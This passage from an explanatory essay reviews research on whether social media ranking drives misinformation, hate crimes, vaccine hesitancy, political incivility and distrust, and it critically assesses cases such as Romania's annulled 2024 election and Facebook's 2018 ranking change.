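
The town effect absorbs lasting differences between towns, and the week effect absorbs anything that affected all of Germany at once, such as a terrorist attack in the news. β then measures whether attacks rose more in towns with many AfD-page users when the page was busier. Attacks did rise more in those towns, most clearly for arson and assault.

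That alone could mean that towns with many far-right residents react more strongly to the same news, whether or not they read Facebook. So Müller and Schwarz examined eight large Facebook outages and hundreds of local internet failures. In those weeks and places, the link between posts and attacks disappeared. The overall link also held when they measured Facebook use by activity on Nutella's page, whose fans were not especially right-wing.

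The outages are a clever source of chance variation, but they provide little data. The study covered 4,466 towns for 111 weeks, or 495,726 town-weeks, with one attack for every 149 town-weeks. The published summary figures imply that severe local internet failures affected only about 310 town-weeks. At the average rate, about two attacks would be expected in those town-weeks, so one or two fewer could produce much of the result. The Facebook outages covered all of Germany and therefore many more attacks, but there were only eight. Most outages in those years lasted minutes or hours, and it is hard to see how a few hours offline could cancel a whole week's effect.

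Later work from the same group gives some independent support. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022) studied a German law that threatens platforms with fines for failing to delete plainly illegal posts. They found that it reduced anti-refugee crimes in towns with more far-right Facebook users. But those towns may have had the most attacks to begin with, and attacks were falling as refugee arrivals fell, so some of their larger drop might have happened without the law.

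Müller and Schwarz argue that Facebook can spread hatred from one place to another and push some people to act on it, not that it creates hatred. They did not check posts for accuracy. Some were plainly false, such as one suggesting a plot to exterminate Germans' genes, but a person can set fire to a hostel out of dislike, without any mistaken belief. The study compared more Facebook use with less, so it doesn't isolate the effect of Facebook's ranking.

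### Two Fox News hosts and the coronavirus

A television channel shows every viewer the same programme, so it is a useful comparison for claims about ranking systems. In early 2020 the two most popular American cable news shows, both on Fox News, disagreed about the coronavirus. Tucker Carlson was warning viewers by early February. Sean Hannity, whose show aired an hour later, played down the danger until late February and did not fully change his tone until mid-March.

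*Misinformation During a Pandemic* (Bursztyn et al., 2020) used the audiences of the Fox News hosts Sean Hannity and Tucker Carlson, which had similar politics, as a natural experiment. In a survey of Fox viewers aged 55 or over, Hannity's audience had started to take precautions several days later than other Fox viewers, and Carlson's had started several days earlier. Counties where Hannity's popularity relative to Carlson's was one standard deviation higher had roughly 30% more COVID-19 cases by mid-March and over 20% more deaths by late March.

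The study used differences in sunset times as a natural experiment. People tend to turn on the television after dark, and the two shows aired at the same moment across the country while the sun set at different times. In some places, the timing of darkness therefore gave one show more viewers than the other, whatever people thought of the hosts. This version of the analysis gave similar results. The gap between counties also began to close after Hannity changed his tone, as expected if his earlier message had caused it.

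One programme could plausibly produce a 30% difference, because even a short delay in taking precautions early in an epidemic leads to many more cases. If cases double every three days, as they roughly did in the United States that March, waiting one extra day leaves a place with 26% more cases. Differences between counties are a more serious concern than the size of the effect. The virus reached some counties weeks before others, and the number of cases a county recorded depended on how many tests it had. Sunset may also affect infections in other ways, for example by changing how long people stay out in the evening.

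Even so, this is some of the better evidence that misleading claims changed behaviour on a large scale and caused deaths, and no ranking system was involved. Hannity's viewers also tended to err in the same direction, and in the jury theorem errors are dangerous when they are correlated.

### Misinformation and vaccination by state and county

The vaccination studies are weaker, although people cite them as proof more often. In *Online misinformation is linked to early COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy and refusal*, Pierri, Perry and colleagues (2022) collected 55 million tweets about vaccines from January to March 2021 and worked out where about 1.7 million of the users lived. For each state and many counties, they calculated the share of the average user's vaccine tweets that linked to low-credibility websites. They compared this with the number of vaccinations in each state during one week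 in late March, and with vaccine hesitancy in a survey that Facebook showed its users.

States where Twitter users shared more links to misinformation had fewer vaccinations, with a correlation of −0.49. The relationship remained after accounting for how Republican each state was. The model predicted about 20% fewer vaccinations in the states with the most misinformation than in those with the least. Across 548 counties, vaccine hesitancy was also higher where users shared more misinformation. This relationship was strongest in Democratic-voting counties, where the model predicted 67% more hesitancy at the top of the misinformation range than at the bottom. In Republican counties, hesitancy was high regardless of how much misinformation users shared.

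None of this shows that the tweets changed anyone's mind, as Pierri and colleagues acknowledge. The data record what people shared, and people who have already decided against a vaccine are more likely to share links that support their decision. County averages can also mislead. Suppose 30% of adults in one county distrust the government, and 10% in another. In both counties, some distrustful people tweet links to an anti-vaccine site, and most distrustful people refuse the vaccine. The first county will have more misinformation and more refusal, even if nobody in either county read the links.

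The researchers used a Granger causality test to try to determine the direction of the relationship. They forecast a county's hesitancy from its hesitancy over the previous six days, then added misinformation from the same six days. Adding misinformation improved the forecast by more than chance would explain, and rises in hesitancy followed rises in misinformation by about two to six days. For states, the improvement fell just short of statistical significance.

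But one thing can forecast another without causing it. If a local clinic reports a bad reaction to the vaccine on Monday, some residents will tweet about it that evening, and others will hear about it during the week and report doubts in the survey. The tweets would come before the doubts without causing them. Pierri and colleagues list genuine safety reports, access to vaccines and changes in infection rates among the factors they could not rule out.

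Only the state comparison uses actual vaccinations, and it has just 50 cases, each with its own rules about who could get a dose that week. The more detailed county results rely on survey answers. The study is compatible with the experiment-based estimate that Facebook links discouraged millions of Americans from getting the vaccine, but its results would look much the same if misinformation mostly followed people's existing attitudes.

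### Romania's annulled election

Courts sometimes have to decide with less evidence than a researcher would want. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put below 10%, came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending and campaigned mainly on TikTok.

On 4 December the president released intelligence reports on the campaign. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and about $381,000 that one user had paid to people who promoted Georgescu. They also accused TikTok of labelling his rivals' videos as election material but not his. TikTok denied treating him differently. Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election, although it had confirmed the first-round result earlier that week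 and Romanians abroad were already voting in the run-off.

The court reasoned that undisclosed funding and hidden use of digital technology, including artificial intelligence, had misled voters and denied the candidates equal opportunities. It did not estimate how many votes this had changed. On 17 December, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into whether TikTok had done enough to stop people from manipulating its recommendations and to control paid political content. The Commission spoke of serious signs of foreign interference but did not say that TikTok had decided the result.

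Nobody published data linking what Romanians saw on TikTok to how they voted. The best evidence of an effect was the timing, since Georgescu's support rose within weeks while the accounts were active. He finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, so the TikTok campaign would have had to supply about one in six of his votes to put him in the run-off. That is far larger than any effect in the American studies. But those studies concern famous candidates and voters with fixed loyalties, while most Romanians had barely heard of Georgescu, and an unknown candidate has more to gain from being seen.

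The rise also had other causes. Voters were angry with the governing parties about prices and corruption, and in October the same court had barred another far-right candidate, whose supporters needed someone else to vote for. The extent of foreign involvement also became less clear. The Romanian news site Snoop reported that, according to tax investigators, the National Liberal Party, one of the governing parties, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that helped Georgescu. The party said that others had hijacked its campaign.

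The case also fits the theory of false beliefs poorly. The court objected to secret funding and coordination, which can give voters a false impression of a candidate's popularity. But a voter who liked what Georgescu said in a video that someone had been paid to share may have held no false belief about his policies. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, said that courts should annul elections only in exceptional cases, when irregularities may have affected the result, and should not rely on classified intelligence alone. It also warned that the effect of an online campaign on voters is hard to prove.

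In March 2025, election officials barred Georgescu from the new election. In May, George Simion, another far-right candidate, won 41% in the first round, although authorities were now watching TikTok closely. Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, beat Simion in the run-off with about 54%. That September, prosecutors charged Georgescu over an alleged plot with a mercenary leader to seize power after the annulment, which he denies. The Commission's investigation of TikTok was still open at the end of 2025, a year after it began.

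## Effects on people who post, on politicians and on public trust

The campaign for Georgescu worked through people who made and shared videos, some of them for money, but most of the studies so far looked at readers. A ranking system also determines how many viewers and likes each post gets, and people may respond by changing what they post. That would change everyone's feed, including the feeds of people in an experiment's comparison group.

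### The same posts in both groups

Suppose that 2% of posts about vaccines would be false if no platform had ever used engagement ranking. With ranking, some authors notice that alarming claims get more reactions and write more of them, until 5% of vaccine posts are false. A researcher then randomly gives volunteers either a ranked feed, in which 6% of the vaccine posts are false, or a chronological one, in which 5% are. The experiment finds that ranking adds one percentage point. The full effect is four points, but three of them reached both groups and cancelled out:

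total effect = (ranked feed − chronological feed) + (chronological feed − chronological feed in a world without ranking) = (6 − 5) + (5 − 2) = 4

An experiment on individual users measures only the first bracket, however many people take part, because one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. Statisticians call this interference. The second bracket can also be negative. For example, Facebook's penalty for sources repeatedly rated false may have led some of them to post fewer falsehoods, which would have benefited users with chronological feeds too.

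Clementson (2026), in the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that debates about platforms have missed the effect of ranking on what people post. Clementson calls engagement ranking a "selection environment" because it rewards some messages over others. People who post learn which messages spread, and the supply of information gradually changes for everyone. If so, Meta's null results could be correct even though ranking did damage. The commentary presents no new data. The political scientist Kevin Munger goes further, arguing that the feedback audiences give to producers is by far the largest effect of social media.

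Recommendation algorithms can change who keeps posting even if nobody learns to post differently. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) gives an example with three creators, who may quit if too few people see their work. One makes broadly popular content, another makes niche content that a small group values highly, and the third makes low-quality content that no group prefers. The second and third creators are both likely to leave. Guaranteeing every creator a minimum of exposure keeps the niche creator, but it also forces users to see the low-quality content. Similarly, a platform that guaranteed some reach to a careful local health reporter might have to give the same to a rumour page.

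Ranking increases the supply of false posts, like their views, only if they attract more reactions than true ones. There is some reason to expect this, since people who make up claims can choose from more startling ones than people who check them. But most of the evidence is about outraged or hostile posts, which can be accurate.

### Learning from likes

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, trained software to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger or disgust at a perceived wrong together with blame or a wish to punish. They applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, that user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. At that rate, a user who writes one outraged tweet a day would write one extra every five to seven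 weeks.

Brady and colleagues call the effect small, but point out that the feedback a political leader receives can increase to much more than double. The effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already adjusted.

A two-day scandal could produce the same pattern. Everyone is angry on Monday, so outraged tweets get many likes, and the user is still angry on Tuesday. The researchers controlled for events that affected all users on a given day, but an event that mattered only to one user's circle could still distort their results.

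The British Psychological Society's *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future* (2021) describes two experiments that the same researchers ran on a simulated Twitter, with 240 people in total. Participants repeatedly chose between an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and the outraged tweets usually earned more likes. Over time, participants chose the outraged ones more often. This is good evidence that people can learn what an audience rewards, because the researchers controlled the rewards. It is weaker evidence about how ordinary users behave, since the participants' task was to collect as many likes as possible.

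Ranking is only partly responsible for this kind of learning, because a chronological feed can display like counts too. In *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression*, Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll (2023) point out that platforms show like counts but seldom counts of negative reactions. In their simulations, people generally expressed more extreme opinions when they could not see the negative counts. Ranking reinforces this learning by showing popular posts to more people, who then add more likes.

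In experiments by Laura Globig, Nora Holtz and Tali Sharot (2023), 951 people used simulated platforms on which social rewards and punishments depended on whether a post was true. These incentives led participants to share more true posts relative to false ones. But participants chose among posts that the researchers supplied, so the experiments do not show what people would write.

### Politicians

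Politicians have an incentive to attack the opposing party. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by politicians and news organisations and found that people were more likely to share posts about the opposing party than posts about the author's own. The effect was much stronger for politicians' posts than for those of news organisations.

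Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022), in *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, tested whether likes and retweets encourage members of Congress to be rude. They scored 1.3 million tweets with software that estimates the chance, from 0 to 100, that a reader would find a text rude. The average score rose from 11.8 in 2009 to 14.5 in 2019. Rude tweets drew more likes and retweets, and politicians whose rude tweets had done especially well tended to be ruder afterwards. According to *The Psychologist*, politicians' speeches on the House floor showed no similar rise, so the cause may be something about Twitter.

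Ordinary Americans' tweets also became ruder over the decade. The rise in rudeness among members of Congress persisted after the researchers adjusted for this, but Twitter had no ranked feed until 2016, so ranking can't explain any rise before then. The study is moderate evidence that feedback affects politicians' tone, and weak evidence that ranking does.

Formentin (2025), in *Feedback dynamics in Politics*, looked for the same loop in 1.6 million tweets by British, Spanish and Greek legislators in 2021. The model predicts the next period's average tone (from −1 for negative to +1 for positive) as

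next tone = α × current tone + β × r⁺ + γ × r⁻

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the shares of retweets that went to positive and negative tweets. Its errors were about 13% smaller than those of a forecast that the tone would stay the same. This is weak evidence, because the retweet shares partly measure tone again. If legislators write more negative tweets in a bad week, negative tweets will collect more of the retweets even if readers don't prefer them.

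### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would promote "meaningful social interactions", mainly between friends and family. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, an investigation for the *Wall Street Journal*, used internal documents to describe how the company scored those interactions. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment 30. Ignoring the extra multipliers for friends and groups, two invented posts by a political party would score as follows:

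| | Likes | Angry reactions | Significant comments | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains a tax policy | 300 | 0 | 5 | 450 |
| Attacks an opponent | 100 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 |

Facebook had cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero by October 2020, according to a *Washington Post* report reprinted in Stars and Stripes (2021). If the other weights had stayed the same, the attack would still have scored higher, by 1,300 points to 450.

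In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported what European parties had told them about a change to the platform's ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that it had moved from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, explicitly because of the change. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack their opponents harshly but "you use what works". Some parties said they had changed policy positions to do better on the platform. If so, ranking affected the choices offered to voters, and it could have done so without changing any reader's beliefs.

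The researchers' account of the complaints is credible because they wrote for colleagues and had little reason to embarrass their employer. The complaints are harder to trust, because a party has good reason to blame Facebook for its own nastiness. The analytics firm Sotrender examined Polish parties' public pages for the *Washington Post* and found that negative posts became more likely to attract many shares after 2018. But Civic Platform, one of the two main parties, had turned more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and its rival, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. The analysis covered only official pages, and much of the abuse may have appeared elsewhere.

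Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study finding that shares of local Republican parties' Facebook posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties, with no similar change on Twitter. This makes a general shift in politics a less likely explanation, but Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, said they could not establish the cause without seeing the algorithm.

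The documents are therefore fairly strong evidence that the change rewarded attacks, and weaker evidence about how far parties changed in response. They also describe early Facebook tests in which false content spread less when the ranking ignored a post's predicted popularity further down a chain of reshares. The company applied this to civic and health posts in spring 2020. Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely, but not to launching it if it noticeably reduced interactions. The tests measured how far false posts spread, but not whether people wrote fewer of them.

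### Payment

Money gives people a reason to post whatever spreads, even if they don't care about politics. In November 2016, Craig Silverman and Lawrence Alexander of BuzzFeed News traced more than 100 American political websites to Veles, a town in what is now North Macedonia. Young people there earned advertising money from sensational and often false stories for Trump supporters. Some said that left-leaning stories they tried did less well on Facebook. This is a clear case of publishers learning from a platform what to post, but it covers one town and relies mostly on what the site owners told reporters.

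Recent figures show that such payments continue. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that 22% of eligible low-credibility accounts on Facebook appeared to earn advertising money, compared with 51% of credible ones. The two rates were much closer on YouTube, so low credibility seems to have little effect on whether an account there earns this money. These figures are good evidence that platforms fund low-credibility accounts, but they do not show what the owners would post without the money, since some may believe what they publish. Researchers could learn more by comparing accounts' posts before and after a platform stopped paying them.

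### Warnings and trust

People greatly overestimate how much false news they see. Americans' average guess of 65% is far above even the highest of the European estimates.

Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, found that observers thought Twitter users were more outraged than the users said they were. The gap was larger for observers who spent more time learning about politics on social media. In experiments, this error made people think that whole groups were more hostile and extreme. If ranking encourages outraged posts, it could create false beliefs about other citizens even if every post were accurate.

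Warnings about misinformation can add to public distrust. In an experiment by Katherine Clayton and colleagues (2020), a general warning about misleading articles on social media made people less likely to believe both false and true headlines. Labels on particular false headlines did not reduce belief in true ones. Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false claims, but also made true information seem less credible. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022) warned people about deepfakes, which are realistic videos fabricated with software. The warnings did not help people detect deepfakes, but did lead them to think that real political videos were fake.

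A general warning does more harm relative to its benefit when people see less false content. Suppose it makes someone five percentage points less likely to believe each story, true or false. If 5% of the stories they see are false, they will reject 19 extra true stories for each extra false one. If 25% are false, as in the TikTok sample, the ratio is three to one. A warning that reduced belief in false stories more than in true ones would do less harm.

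False content can also lower trust directly. Sacha Altay, Benjamin Lyons and Ariana Modirrousta-Galian (2024) showed people sets of headlines, between 17% and 83% of which were false. Those who saw more false headlines trusted the news less, though they were no worse at telling true from false. All these experiments are good evidence that warnings about false news can make people doubt true news as well. But because they measured reactions soon afterwards, they cannot show whether years of alarm about false news have lowered trust across a society.

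### What the Pew survey measures

Public alarm is widespread. In a Pew Research Center survey of 37 countries, most people said that social media leads to manipulation and division, but most also said that it informs people and gives them a voice in politics (Fagan, 2026, *Across the Globe, People Increasingly Say Social Media Is Harming Democracy*). According to AsiaOne's *Social media harms democracy by spreading rumours, survey shows* (2026), the share who called it bad for democracy had risen in 16 of the 26 countries with earlier figures, and was 64% in the United States.

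These answers don't measure harm, because nobody can observe the democracy their country would have without social media. They also don't seem to track exposure to false content closely. The American figure was also 64% in 2022, according to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Majority Says Social Media Bad for Democracy, Uncertain of Religious Impact* (2022), before Twitter changed owners and several platforms cut back fact-checking. People in rich countries were more worried than people in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria, yet researchers expect more false content in poorer countries, where platforms moderate less.

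Respondents may also have had other complaints in mind. St. Aubin (2026) reports in *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much Power* that about seven in ten Americans think social media companies have too much power in politics, and 55% think the same of news outlets. Many people may also have been thinking of how easily others are fooled. Altay and Alberto Acerbi found that the best predictor of worry about misinformation was believing that other people are easier to fool than oneself. That belief could damage democracy, since someone who thinks the other side's voters have been fooled has less reason to accept losing to them.

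### Experiments on whole communities

To measure effects on the supply of posts, researchers would have to change the incentives of people who post, which means changing the feeds of most of their readers. They could do this by randomising whole communities, such as towns or language groups, to give a new ranking system to everyone, half the users or nobody. Comparing untreated users in the half-changed communities with users in the unchanged ones would measure interference, the effect of some users' new feeds on other users, because the two groups would differ only in that respect.

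This takes a larger sample, because people in the same community resemble one another and each adds less information. The required number of people grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number surveyed in each community and ρ is their similarity, from 0 to 1. An ordinary experiment needs about 12,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 s.d. With 100 people per community and a ρ of 0.01, it would need about 25,000 people in 250 communities. At $20 per survey, each round would cost $500,000. The platform would also have to change the feeds of perhaps millions of people and accept any loss of advertising. Even then, a national politician would have little reason to change tone for a few towns.

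Staggering a change by region or country would catch more of those politicians. Researchers would calculate

effect = (after − before, where ranking changed) − (after − before, where it had not yet changed)

If false posts fell from 10% to 7% of health posts in the first regions to get a new ranking, and from 10% to 9% in regions still waiting for it, the estimated effect would be a reduction of two percentage points. A company that already planned to change its ranking would only need to choose the order of regions at random and share the data. Facebook has already varied its ranking by country, when it reduced the influence of reshares in places such as Ethiopia and Myanmar.

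The main drawback is the time required. If people take up to six months to adapt, five steps would last two and a half years, during which the company would have to avoid other major changes. With only a few dozen regions, an election or disease outbreak in some of them could hide the effect or be mistaken for it. Getting each person's consent would be impractical, so an ethics board would have to decide whether researchers could expose a whole region to a system that might make its politics worse.

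Ranking systems also learn from experiments. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a platform chose users at random and, for them, boosted late-night videos of celebrities reminding people to sleep. These users' responses gave the system new data about what they liked. If the same system also ranks the comparison group's feeds, those data could change what that group sees, so a careful trial might need a separate copy of the system for each group.

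Researchers could run a smaller version on an open network such as Bluesky without a company's permission. They could recruit groups of people who mostly read one another, give each group a different feed and track what its members write over a year. This would cost much less, but few politicians or paid creators depend on such groups for their audience.
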